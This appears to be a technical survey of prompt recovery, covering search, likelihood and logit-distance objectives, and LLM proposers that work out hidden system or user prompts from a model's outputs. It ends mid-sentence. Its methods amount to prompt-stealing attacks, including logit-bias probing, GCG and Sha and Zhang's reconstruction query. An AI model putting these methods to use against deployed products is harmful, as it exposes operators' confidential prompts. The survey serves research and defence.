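# Recovering Hidden Prompts from a Language Model's Outputs by Optimization and Search

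## What is hidden, what is seen, and how a search proceeds

Prompt recovery, also called language model inversion, is the task of working out a language model's prompt from its output. A language model is a program that continues text. The prompt is the text it receives, and the output is the text it produces. Commercial chatbots usually combine two prompts. The company behind the product writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede every conversation, and the customer types a user prompt, which contains their current request. The customer sees the reply but not the system prompt.

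One way to recover a prompt is to train a second model on many prompts and their outputs until it can predict the prompt from the output. A search instead guesses a prompt, runs it through the model, measures how closely the new output matches the observed one, and improves the guess. In this report, the target model is the language model that produced the observed outputs, the target output is what a guess has to reproduce, a candidate prompt is a guess, and the objective is the number that measures the match.

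Companies have commercial reasons to conceal prompts. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes carefully engineered prompts as valuable property of firms that build on language models. Users may have a milder interest in them. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) gives the example of someone who likes a marketing plan and wants the prompt behind it to get an equally good plan for another product.

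Sometimes the developer lacks the prompt. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) imagine a quiz model called TriviaLLM and a customer, User58, who publicly complains that it told the family "Your face is ugly". User58 posts the output but not the input. The developer owns the model, has the output, and needs to know whether any plausible prompt would have produced it.

### Tokens, logits and decoding

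Models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research still uses, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and the Qwen 2.5 models have 151,936.

A model produces its output one token at a time. At each step, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out, it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities: token i, with logit zᵢ, gets the probability

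P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. If it draws the token at random according to these probabilities, it is sampling. If it always takes the likeliest token, which is what a temperature of zero amounts to, it is decoding greedily.

The difference matters for recovery because, under sampling, one prompt yields different outputs on different runs, so two dissimilar texts may come from the same prompt. Greedy decoding removes the random sampling, but some variation remains. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned changed slightly from one request to the next.

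Either way, the text shows only the chosen token at each step, while the logits contain much more information. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of the most likely tokens barely changed, but those of the many unlikely tokens still showed a trace of the replacement.

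### Three kinds of access

What a searcher can do depends on what the target model gives back.

A searcher who can see only the model's text output can send candidate prompts and compare the wording of the replies with the target output. That is enough for a search in which another language model proposes the candidates, or one that mutates a population of candidates and keeps those whose replies are most like the target.

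Some services also return part of the logits, usually as log probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax probabilities) for a few of the most likely tokens. A search can then score a candidate prompt by how probable it makes the target output, which is a finer signal than shared words. The families of search stay the same, since these scores don't show which way to change a prompt. A service that lists only the top five tokens may leave out the one the search needs to score.

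Only some endpoints offer this middle kind of access. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return between 5 and 20 log probabilities. Access has become more limited among the large closed models. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI cut the maximum from 20 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2 and made access depend on the configuration, Google withdrew log probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models never offered them.

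A service can reveal a model's probabilities without listing them. Many services let customers add a logit bias, a fixed bonus for a chosen token. Morris and colleagues find the smallest bonus that makes a token the greedy choice, which equals the gap in log probability between that token and the most likely one. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovers the full distribution. The number of queries (calls to the model) is the vocabulary size times the bits of precision wanted, so ten bits on a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 320,000 queries for a single output position.

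White-box access, meaning full access to the weights, adds gradients. A gradient measures how fast the objective would rise or fall with each small change in the input, which helps identify the tokens worth changing. Gradient-guided token swaps and gradient descent on a relaxation (which replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens) both depend on it. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public. Even white-box access does not guarantee access to the logits of the target output. TriviaLLM's developer can compute anything about a candidate prompt, but only one sentence of text survives from the original event.

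### Two rounds of a search

In an invented example, a recipe app runs a language model with greedy decoding, and a user types *Suggest two quick dinners with eggs*. The searcher sees only the reply, *Try a cheese omelette or egg fried rice.* The searcher can query the same model, and scores each candidate prompt by how many of the reply's eight words appear in the output it produces.

In round one the searcher tries three guesses. *Suggest a quick breakfast* produces *Porridge with banana takes five minutes*, which shares nothing with the target output. *How do I cook rice?* produces *Rinse the rice, then boil it for twelve minutes* and scores one. *What can I cook with eggs?* produces *Try a cheese omelette or some scrambled eggs* and scores five. The searcher keeps the third guess and drops the other two.

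In round two, the searcher notices that the target output lists two dishes and adds that detail to the surviving guess. *Name two egg dishes* produces *A cheese omelette and egg fried rice*, which scores six. *Suggest two quick meals with eggs* produces the target output word for word. It scores eight out of eight, the highest possible score, so the search stops. The recovered prompt is still wrong, because the user wrote "dinners", not "meals".

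Real searches differ mainly in how they revise candidates. Li and Klabjan have a language model compare each candidate's output with the observed ones, summarise the differences and use them to rewrite the candidate. A genetic algorithm replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps pieces of text at random, then discards the candidates that score poorly. Gradient methods calculate which substitutions are likely to improve the score.

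Search methods are needed because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form 50,257¹⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴⁷. Testing a billion per second would take about 10³⁸ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. With the Qwen 2.5 vocabulary, the number of sequences rises to nearly 10⁵². Even two tokens allow 2.5 billion combinations, and Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) calculate in *GPT, But Backwards* that 100,000 blind tries would cover 0.004% of them. The searcher often doesn't know the prompt's length either, and may have to repeat the search for each plausible length.

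The loop resembles ordinary prompt optimization, which improves an instruction automatically, but it starts with less information. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Li and Klabjan point out that prompt optimization starts with a known task and an initial instruction, and typically uses more than 50 pairs of inputs and correct outputs. In recovery, the task is unknown, and there may be only five outputs to work from, none of which is a single correct answer.

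To build an inverter, Morris and colleagues assembled 2.33 million prompts, collected the next-token probabilities that each one produced, and trained a 222-million-parameter model to map the probabilities back to the prompt. Recovering a new prompt then takes little more than one pass through the inverter. Search needs no training set, but it starts from scratch for every prompt. Li and Klabjan report using 230 queries per recovered prompt with their search method, while the text-based inverter output2prompt needed 64 outputs for each of 30,000 training prompts, or 1.92 million queries, before it could recover any. An inverter also does worse on prompts unlike those in its training data.

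### What counts as success

The egg example leaves it open whether the search succeeded. That depends on the goal, and the literature has three.

Exact recovery means finding the original prompt token for token. *Suggest two quick meals with eggs* fails.

Weak inversion, a term from Skapars and colleagues in 2024, is a looser goal than recovering the exact prompt. If x is the original prompt and y is the target output, a weak inversion is any prompt x′ with P(y | x′) ≥ P(y | x). Here P(y | x) is the probability of y given x, which is the product of the probabilities of y's successive tokens. We can't tell from the text alone whether "meals" qualifies, because greedy decoding shows which token was most probable at each step but not how probable it was.

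Functional similarity compares everything the two prompts might produce, not just the one output. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) measures it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaging log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p) over many outputs d drawn from the original prompt p\*, where p is the candidate. The divergence is zero only when the two prompts give the same distribution over outputs. On this measure, "meals" probably does well but not perfectly, since over many samples it would produce some breakfasts.

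Researchers do not always distinguish between these. Zhao and colleagues combine two of them in one definition, under which a stolen prompt should resemble the original as closely as possible and make the model respond similarly on a set of test inputs. *PTP* (2026), which presents a trained inverter, counts any prompt as a solution if its outputs match the observed response to within a tolerance, so "meals" is a correct answer by its definition.

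To grade a recovered prompt, researchers compare it with the original, which they can do only in tests where they know the original. There are four usual measures:

- Exact match is the share of prompts recovered token for token.
- BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, scores the overlap of short runs of consecutive words, so it rewards correct order.
- Token F1 ignores order. It is the harmonic mean of two fractions: how much of the guess appears in the original, and how much of the original appears in the guess. Counting words as tokens, "meals" for "dinners" scores five sixths.
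- Cosine similarity compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to each text so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists.

The choice of measure can make the same result look modest or nearly perfect. For one set of prompts recovered from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, Morris and colleagues report 27% exact matches, a BLEU of 59, a token F1 of 78 and a cosine similarity of 95, each out of 100. Cosine similarity needs the most caution because even random text can score far above zero. Skapars and colleagues began their 2024 searches with random strings that had a BLEU and a token F1 of zero against the true prompts, but a cosine similarity of 70.

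### A short history

The search tools are slightly older than the problem of recovering hidden prompts. In 2023, Jones and colleagues published ARCA and Zou and colleagues published GCG, two white-box methods that look for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen output. They were designed to audit models or break their safeguards, so there was no original prompt to find.

Morris and colleagues named language model inversion in November 2023 and trained a model to do it. Their inverter did well when given probabilities, but the version given only text recovered no prompt exactly. In the same month, Melamed and colleagues applied GCG to the outputs of a known prompt and found strings that worked much like the original but were unreadable to people.

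In July 2024, Skapars and colleagues tested whether search without gradients could recover prompts exactly from text, which training had not achieved. After 2,400 minutes, the search had recovered none exactly. In November, Li and Klabjan used a language model to propose candidate prompts and judged the results by closeness of meaning instead of exact wording.

In July 2025, Skapars and colleagues showed that search can recover short prompts exactly under generous conditions. Their SODA algorithm recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens, using the weights of a 33-million-parameter model and the full logits of one output token.

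## How a candidate prompt is scored against the observed outputs

In the egg example, the searcher counted shared words and gave full marks to a wrong prompt. Skapars and colleagues describe what a better objective would do. Let x be the original prompt, x′ a candidate, and Φ an objective that the search tries to lower. Ideally, Φ has two properties:

- Φ is zero when x′ = x.
- Φ is above zero for every other x′.

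Suppose an objective had two properties: the original prompt always scores zero, and every other prompt scores above zero. A score of zero would then prove that the searcher had found the original prompt, and a lowest score above zero across all possible prompts would prove that no prompt produced the target output. A search that stops early can't prove the latter because it doesn't determine the lowest score. The objectives in use have only one of these properties, have neither, or are only expected to have both.

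### Word overlap

Li and Klabjan, who work with text alone, compare each candidate's reply with the observed outputs using ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share, ignoring their order, on a scale from 0 to 1. They work from five outputs of the same hidden prompt, so each candidate's reply gets five overlaps, s₁ to s₅, which they combine into one score:

score = (mean(s) + max(s)) / 2

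Suppose the overlaps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.8, so the score is 0.6.

The score includes the maximum because a model that samples can answer one prompt in very different ways. If the hidden prompt asks for a business idea, the five outputs may describe five different businesses, and the reply to a good candidate may resemble only one of them. A vague reply that overlaps 0.45 with every output would have a higher mean than the reply above, although it is not close to any of them. But the maximum alone can be high because of one accidental resemblance. A reply with overlaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.85 would win on the maximum, but its combined score is only 0.55.

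Li and Klabjan checked this by running their search with the mean alone, the maximum alone and an equally weighted combination of the two, on three sets of 100 prompts. With either score alone, the recovered prompts had lower cosine similarity to the originals than with the combination. They didn't test other weights, so the experiment doesn't show that equal weights are best.

The score is also noisy, because Li and Klabjan test each candidate with a single sampled reply. Suppose candidate A would average 0.55 over many replies and candidate B 0.50, with single replies to each having a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, B outscores A about one time in three. Averaging four replies per candidate cuts this to about one in five but takes four times as many test queries. The noise also builds up over a search because Li and Klabjan's method carries old scores forward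 from round to round, so a mediocre candidate keeps its high score if it once drew a reply that happened to score well. Even the original prompt has no guaranteed score, since a fresh reply to it will usually differ from all five observed outputs.

A searcher who can make more queries can compare groups of outputs instead. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* presents Prompt Detective, a method for checking whether a service is using a particular system prompt. It collects a group of outputs for each of the two prompts being compared and tests statistically whether their distributions differ. This method is better for confirming one strong candidate than for ranking dozens.

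Word overlap can mislead even without noise. A reply that makes the same points in different words scores badly, while the candidate *Repeat this: Try a cheese omelette or egg fried rice* would score eight out of eight in the egg example. Several different outputs help, because a prompt that quotes one of them does poorly on the others. But in one of Li and Klabjan's tests, the five outputs were identical and contained only ASCII symbols, so there were no words to compare.

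### Likelihood

A searcher with access to the model's probabilities can score each candidate by calculating how probable it makes the observed texts, without generating any replies. Melamed and colleagues show that this score is closely related to functional similarity.

Their measure of functional similarity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log P(d | x) − log P(d | x′) over the texts d that the model might produce from x. No one can average over every possible text, but the observed outputs d₁ to dₙ are a sample of them, so the searcher can estimate the divergence as

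(1/n) Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | x) − (1/n) Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | x′)

The searcher can't calculate the first term, because it contains the hidden prompt. But that term has no x′ in it, so it is the same number for every candidate and can't affect which one comes out lowest. Dropping it, along with the constant 1/n, leaves

L(x′) = −Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | x′)

The candidate that minimizes L also minimizes the estimated divergence. It is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the prompt under which the observed texts are most probable.

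Suppose three observed texts have log probabilities of −20, −22 and −18 under the original prompt, and −25, −26 and −21 under a candidate. The differences are 5, 4 and 3, so the estimated divergence is their mean, 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This means that a text is, on geometric average, about 55 times (e⁴) as probable under the original prompt as under the candidate.

The searcher sees only the candidate's three numbers, which add up to −72. If another candidate totals −69, it is better by an average of 1 nat per text. But the searcher can't tell whether the original prompt's total is 3 nats higher still or 30. L is 60 at the original prompt in this example, not zero, so the searcher has no known value to aim for.

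A candidate can also fit the observed texts better than the prompt that produced them. For example, a candidate that gives the three texts log-probabilities of −19, −21 and −17 has an estimated divergence of −1 nat, although the true divergence can never be negative. More texts make this less likely, and Melamed and colleagues use 100 per prompt. In a separate experiment, they optimized vectors instead of words and tested the result on 100 new texts. The recovered vectors behaved more like the original prompt when the optimization had used more texts.

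A wrong prompt can most easily outscore the true one when the only observed output is a single short one. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) used the gradient method GCG on 371 questions with short factual answers, searching for a prompt for each answer by likelihood alone. Many of the resulting strings made the answer more probable than the real question did. For the answer *Sebastian Vettel*, GCG produced a string that began *Bin whose_copy accused Plantae.VERSION*. The paper calls the problem ill-posed, meaning the data do not determine a single solution.

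A garbled prompt can score better than a readable one, even with 100 outputs. One of Melamed and colleagues' hidden prompts was *Describe the star formation process.* Given the outputs, GPT-4 guessed *What leads to the creation of new stars?*, which had a divergence of 16.3 nats from the original. A garbled string containing *of stars efect* had a divergence of only 4.4 nats. The garbled string is better for reproducing the original prompt's behaviour, but GPT-4's guess is much more useful for finding out what the user typed.

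The size of a divergence is also hard to interpret without the length of the text, because it adds up over all the tokens. Four nats is 0.4 per token in a ten-token reply but only 0.02 per token in a 200-token reply. Melamed and colleagues chose this measure partly because of Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the probabilities two prompts give to any set of outputs differ by at most √(KL/2). At 2 nats, that limit reaches 1, the largest difference possible, so the inequality gives no guarantee for the garbled string at 4.4 nats.

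Services that return log probabilities usually give them only for text the model has just generated, but scoring a candidate prompt by likelihood requires them for text that already exists. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, calls these prompt log probabilities. Inspect can get them only through vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, or through Amazon's SageMaker with vLLM behind it. The page recommends sending raw text because the markers that separate speakers in a chat distort the probabilities. In prompt recovery, those markers have to stay if the hidden prompt had them, and Melamed and colleagues kept the target model's chat template throughout.

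### The greedy-decoding gap

If the target model decodes greedily, every token in the target output was the most probable one at its position. Skapars and colleagues turn this into an objective:

Φ_txt = Σᵢ [maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the target output, and a ranges over the whole vocabulary. At each position, the formula subtracts the probability of the token that appeared from the probability of the most likely token, both computed given the candidate prompt. The difference is zero when the two tokens are the same.

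In the egg example, the candidate *What can I cook with eggs?* produced *Try a cheese omelette or some scrambled eggs*, while the target output was *Try a cheese omelette or egg fried rice*. If each word is one token, the first five match and add nothing. Suppose that at the sixth position the candidate gives *some* a probability of 0.5 and *egg* 0.3. This adds the difference, 0.2, to the total. The calculation then continues as if the model had chosen *egg*. If *fried* and then *rice* are the most likely next words, they add nothing and the total stays at 0.2. Word overlap gave this candidate five out of eight, but the gap shows that the model would have reproduced the whole output if it had chosen *egg* over the slightly more likely *some*.

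The greedy-decoding gap also avoids one of the problems with likelihood. Suppose the original prompt gives the two tokens of a short output probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, each the highest at its position, while a gibberish prompt gives them 0.9 and 0.9. The gibberish prompt has the higher likelihood, 0.81 against 0.2, but both prompts have a gap of zero, so the original ties for first place.

The score often cannot distinguish the original prompt from others, because the gap is zero for every prompt that leads to the same text, including *Suggest two quick meals with eggs*. The original prompt is guaranteed a gap of zero only if the model decoded greedily. If the model was sampling and chose a token with probability 0.3 when another had 0.5, the original prompt has a gap of at least 0.2, and a wrong prompt may have a smaller one. Skapars and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems rarely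 decode greedily.

To calculate the gap, the searcher needs the probabilities of the most likely token and the target token at each position. A list of the top five tokens may omit the target token. The model's developer can always calculate the gap from the weights, so this objective suits a case like TriviaLLM, where only the text has survived, if the model was decoding greedily.

### The distance between logit distributions

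If someone recorded the model's probabilities along with its output, the searcher can compare whole distributions:

Φ_logit = Σᵢ D(p(· | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁))

The dot stands for every token in the vocabulary, and D measures the distance between two distributions. Skapars and colleagues allow any D that is zero when the distributions are identical. The formula contains the hidden prompt x, but the searcher doesn't need to know it because the second distribution has already been recorded.

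With a vocabulary of three tokens, the original prompt might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a candidate gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the model outputs the first token, likelihood can't distinguish the two prompts, because both give that token a probability of 0.5. The greedy-decoding gap is also zero for both. But the absolute differences between the two distributions add up to 0.2, which shows that the candidate isn't the original prompt.

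The extra information greatly improves prompt recovery. Skapars and colleagues ran their SODA algorithm on random prompts of up to three tokens, changing only how much of the output it could use. With one output token and the greedy-decoding gap, it recovered 0.7% of the prompts exactly. A hundred output tokens raised this to 16.7%. With one output token and its full set of logits, it recovered 99.9%.

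This objective is zero at the original prompt by construction, provided that the model's calculations are repeatable. Skapars and colleagues expect it to be zero only there because of a theorem about hidden states, the lists of numbers from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token.

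The proof fixes two prompts and treats the distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in the measure-zero set, and the paper shows that gradient descent almost surely doesn't move them into it.

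The paper also looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and no two prompts had the same last-token state in any model tested. Someone could build an exception, for example by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same internal representation.

This theorem covers hidden states, but the objective uses probabilities. The model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce logits, then applies the softmax to get probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so two different hidden states could in principle produce the same probabilities. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it is unlikely when a state of 768 numbers determines 50,257 logits, as in the small model that Skapars and colleagues mostly used, and their tests support this expectation.

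The original prompt can also be hard to find, even when it is the only exact match. Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm that recovered all 100 test prompts, but it works one token at a time from the hidden states at every position of the prompt. A searcher with only output probabilities has to get all the tokens right before the distance reaches zero. A wrong prompt may also come very close to zero, so rounding or small variations between requests can make it hard to distinguish from the original.

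The main obstacle is getting the token probabilities from the original run. Skapars and colleagues point out that some interfaces display them. The OpenAI Playground and llama.cpp, a program for running open models, highlight each token according to its probability, so even a screenshot could reveal some of this information. Less of it is often available for newer models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for models in the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

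### The fluency penalty

People usually write prompts in ordinary language, and none of the objectives so far takes this into account. A fluency penalty does so by adding a term for how improbable the candidate is as a piece of text:

Φ_fluent = −Σᵢ log p(x′ᵢ | x′₁…x′ᵢ₋₁), for i = 2 to n

The penalty is summed over the tokens of the candidate prompt, starting with the second because the first has nothing before it. The searcher multiplies the penalty by a weight and adds the result to one of the other objectives. Calculating the penalty requires only a language model that can score text, which need not be the target model.

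The penalty is almost never zero, even for the original prompt, so a different prompt can have the lowest total. Suppose the original has a logit distance of 0 and a penalty of 40, while a more ordinary-sounding candidate has a distance of 0.1 and a penalty of 20. With a weight of 0.009, the value Skapars and colleagues use, the original totals 0.36 and the candidate 0.28. Even a search that always finds the lowest total will then return the wrong prompt. In this example, that happens at any weight above 0.005.

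The penalty works better the more ordinary the hidden prompt is. In Skapars and colleagues' tests with full logits, it lowered exact recovery of random token sequences from 79.5% to 75.3%. It raised recovery from 87.6% to 88.7% on Reddit comments, and from 95.7% to 98.1% on children's stories like those in the model's training data. They describe the effect on natural text as minor, but on the stories it cut failures by more than half.

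Nando Tezoh and colleagues give the penalty a justification from probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a question q given an answer a is proportional to P(a | q) × P(q), where P(q), the prior, is how probable the question was before anyone saw the answer. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

A candidate prompt can be scored by the likelihood objective plus a fluency penalty with a weight of one, which accounts for how plausible the prompt is in advance. Searching by likelihood alone treats every string of tokens as equally plausible, which would explain why the results are so often gibberish.

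Bayes' rule also suggests how large the weight should be. Melamed and colleagues average the log-likelihood over their 100 texts, then add the penalty with a weight γ. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign for the effect they describe.) Averaging divides the total log-likelihood by 100, so the log-prior should be divided by 100 too, which gives γ = 0.01. They used 0.05 in their main comparison, five times as much. The penalty made their prompts more readable but less faithful. On 70% of prompts, the search without it came closer to the original's behaviour. Overweighting the prior may explain some of that loss.

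Adding the prior doesn't ensure that a search finds a fluent prompt. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added it to GCG and started from random tokens, the results were still mostly gibberish. The results were much more fluent when the search started from a question written by a model trained to work backwards from answers. Their own method starts from the same kind of guess and draws questions at random in proportion to their probability under Bayes' rule. A language model rated this method's questions the most plausible of those from four methods in 329 of 371 cases.

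A plausible question can still be the wrong one. For the answer *Roger Federer*, the method returned *who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page*, but the real question was *who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title*. A two-word answer contains little information about how the question was phrased, so most of the wording has to come from the prior.

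## Language models that propose and revise candidate prompts

A general-purpose language model has processed many questions and answers in training, so it can supply a prior that nobody has to write by hand. Given an output, it can guess the prompt directly, and the guess is normally a readable sentence. The model that guesses, called the proposer, may be the target model or a different one. In the simplest case, it needs only the output's text.

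### One answer, one guess

Sha and Zhang (2024), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a single answer and asked: "What question are you asked if you can generate the following answer?" When ChatGPT had also written the answers, its guesses had an average cosine similarity of 83.2 out of 100 to the real questions. For answers from Meta's LLaMA the figure was 79.4. (Studies use different embedding models, so these scores are only comparable within a study.)

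One user had asked *Where do movies find newborn babies?* and wondered whether the babies were fake or borrowed. ChatGPT guessed *How are newborn babies portrayed in movies and television shows?*, which kept the topic but not the user's question. Sha and Zhang also told ChatGPT to act as a "prompt reconstructor". It then guessed a question about the restrictions that come with each method of portraying babies, which the user hadn't mentioned. Even so, this wording had the highest average similarity of the three they tried, at 86.5, compared with 81.3 for a request that included a worked example.

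The guesses were much worse when the hidden prompt contained sample questions and answers for the target model to imitate. Similarity fell to 45.0, because the output answered only the last question and revealed little about the samples before it.

A smaller proposer is more sensitive to the wording of the request. Give, Zaoral and Bruno (2024), in *Uncovering Hidden Intentions*, used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, as both target and proposer on 900 instructions written by people. When they asked it which prompt had generated the text, its guesses had a similarity score of 54. When they told it to return only the prompt, the score rose to 70. Adding three examples of outputs with their prompts raised the two scores to 75 and 79, so the wording mattered less once the proposer had examples.

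These scores come from fairly favourable cases. Give and colleagues left out tasks such as classification, because nobody can recover a prompt from the answer "Yes". With three examples, scores on the remaining types of prompt ranged from 74 for creative writing to 84 for general questions.

They also trained the same model further on pairs of outputs and prompts, which raised the average only from 79 to 81, or to 83 with extra synthetic prompts. In one mistake by the best of these trained versions, the hidden prompt was *How many months have 28 days?* The target model replied that all twelve have at least 28, then went through the lengths of the months. The guess was *What is the number of days in each month of a normal year?* This was a reasonable guess from the reply, but the target model had listed the lengths without being asked.

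### Several answers to the same prompt

Li and Klabjan ran into the same problem in the first of four versions of their method, Reverse Prompt Engineering. They gave GPT-3.5 one answer to a prompt about start-up ideas and asked it to infer the prompt. Its guess included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which were all in the answer but not in the original prompt. One answer isn't enough to distinguish the details the prompt required from those the target model happened to add.

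In the second version, they gave the proposer five answers, told it that all five came from one prompt, and again asked for a single guess. The new guess left out customer service and data analytics. It also recovered more of what the original prompt did contain, including the number two, AI and the request for missions.

The proposer can treat whatever the five replies share as evidence about the prompt and discount the rest, because details that the target model adds by chance are unlikely to appear in all five. Suppose the target model mentions data analytics in 40% of its replies to this prompt. One reply will often contain it, but the chance that five independent replies all do is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A subject named in the prompt will appear in nearly every reply.

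The method is less able to distinguish the prompt's effects from the target model's habits. If the model adds some detail to 90% of its replies, all five will contain it 59% of the time. If it ends every reply with an offer of further help, no number of replies will show whether the prompt included that instruction. The replies also have to differ from one another. Under greedy decoding, five replies to one prompt would be almost identical and would give the proposer little more information than one.

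### Testing and revising the guesses

The third version adds a check on the guessed prompt, which the first two lack. The proposer writes five candidate prompts from the five observed outputs, a language model answers each candidate, and the candidate whose reply has the best combined word-overlap score is selected.

The fourth version, the full method, starts with those five scored candidates and puts them through five rounds of revision. Each round goes as follows:

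1. For each candidate, the proposer lists the differences between the candidate's reply and the observed outputs.
2. The proposer summarises these differences.
3. Using the summary as a guide, it rewrites the candidate.
4. A language model answers the five rewritten candidates, and the searcher scores the replies.
5. The best five of the ten old and new candidates go on to the next round.

After the fifth round, the candidate with the highest score is the recovered prompt.

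Suppose the hidden prompt is *Suggest three names for a bakery and explain each one*, and a candidate is *Suggest some names for a bakery*. The candidate produces ten names with no explanations, while each observed output has three names and a sentence about each. The proposer can use both differences to add the missing instructions in one edit. A search that changed words at random would have to find "three" and "explain" by chance.

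Li and Klabjan describe their method as inspired by the genetic algorithm. Such algorithms usually change candidates at random (mutation) and combine parts of two candidates into a new one (crossover). Li and Klabjan's method replaces random mutation with edits by a language model and omits crossover, so every new candidate has exactly one parent.

Without crossover, the method can't merge a bakery candidate that asks for three names with another that asks for explanations. One of the two has to gain the missing instruction through a later edit. The five candidates can also become very alike, because a parent and its rewritten version may both survive and the scoring rule doesn't reward variety. A single first guess and its descendants can fill two places in the pool after one round, four after two, and all five after three.

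When Li and Klabjan compared the four versions, the full method's prompts had the highest cosine similarity to the originals, and those from the version with five tested guesses came second. Both testing and revising therefore seem to help. But that version needs at most about ten language model calls, while the full method uses 230. The comparison doesn't show whether revision works better than using the other 220 calls to propose and test about a hundred more first guesses.

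### Which prompts are easy to recover

Li and Klabjan tested the full method on three sets of 100 prompts, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer. The mixed set has 20 prompts from each of five collections: role-playing instructions, maths word problems, questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, simple instructions, and creative writing tasks. The easy set contains only simple instructions, and the hard set only role-playing instructions. These tell a model to act as, for example, a food critic or a Python interpreter, often with detailed rules about what it may write.

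On the mixed set, the recovered prompts had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 80.1 when the outputs came from GPT-3.5 and 78.6 when they came from Llama 2 Chat. Recovery was therefore nearly as good when the outputs came from a model other than the one proposing the prompts. On the hard set, the scores were 7.1 points lower for GPT-3.5 and 3.6 points lower for Llama 2 Chat. Scores on the easy set were between those on the mixed and hard sets.

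The scores depend heavily on the embedding model. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Klabjan reported a score of 90.1 for the mixed set with GPT-3.5 outputs using one of OpenAI's embedding models, and 71.2 using another. The drop from the mixed set to the hard set was 4.8 points with the first model and 11.9 with the second. The published version averages over four embedding models, so the result depends less on any one of them but is no easier to interpret. The ranking of the three sets is more informative than the scores.

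The easy set scored lower than the mixed one, which Li and Klabjan attribute to the maths problems in the mixed set. A language model that solves a word problem tends to restate it first. If the prompt is about a train with 48 passengers, 13 of whom get off, the solution will probably mention the train, the 48 passengers and the 13 who left. The proposer then only has to turn these statements back into a question. But a simple instruction such as *Give some tips for staying healthy* may produce several paragraphs about sleep, vegetables and exercise, none of which the prompt mentions, so the prompt's words make up a much smaller part of the output.

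Prompts that restrict the output are the hardest to recover because they leave the proposer less text to work from. One hidden prompt in the hard set told the target model to act as an artist, use ASCII characters (ordinary keyboard symbols) to draw whatever object the user named, and write nothing else. The five observed outputs were all the same drawing of a cat. The recovered prompt asked for an ASCII drawing of a cat and then included the drawing.

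This is an extreme case of the start-up problem. Because the five outputs were identical, the proposer had no differences from which to infer that the cat was incidental. The outputs also gave little evidence of the rule against explanations, since a drawing without an explanation might come from a prompt that forbids explanations or from one that doesn't mention them. Li and Klabjan acknowledge that their method could be improved for cases where the outputs contain so little information.

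They measured success only by cosine similarity, so their results don't show how often the method recovers the exact wording. *PTP* measured exact matches as well when it ran the full method on 100 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the target. The recovered prompts had a cosine similarity of 65.3 to the originals and an exact-match score of 0.64 out of 100. The token F1 was lower, at 0.26, which is impossible under the usual definitions because every exact match has a perfect F1. The safest reading is that exact recovery was close to zero.

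The replies to the recovered prompts scored much higher, with a cosine similarity of 88.8 to the original replies, as one would expect when the search chooses candidates by their replies and never sees the original prompt.

### Uncertainty as a clue

A searcher with only one output can't compare several answers to see which details recur. If the service returned log probabilities along with that output, they can partly take the place of the missing answers. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *DORY*, measure the target model's uncertainty about each token of the output as

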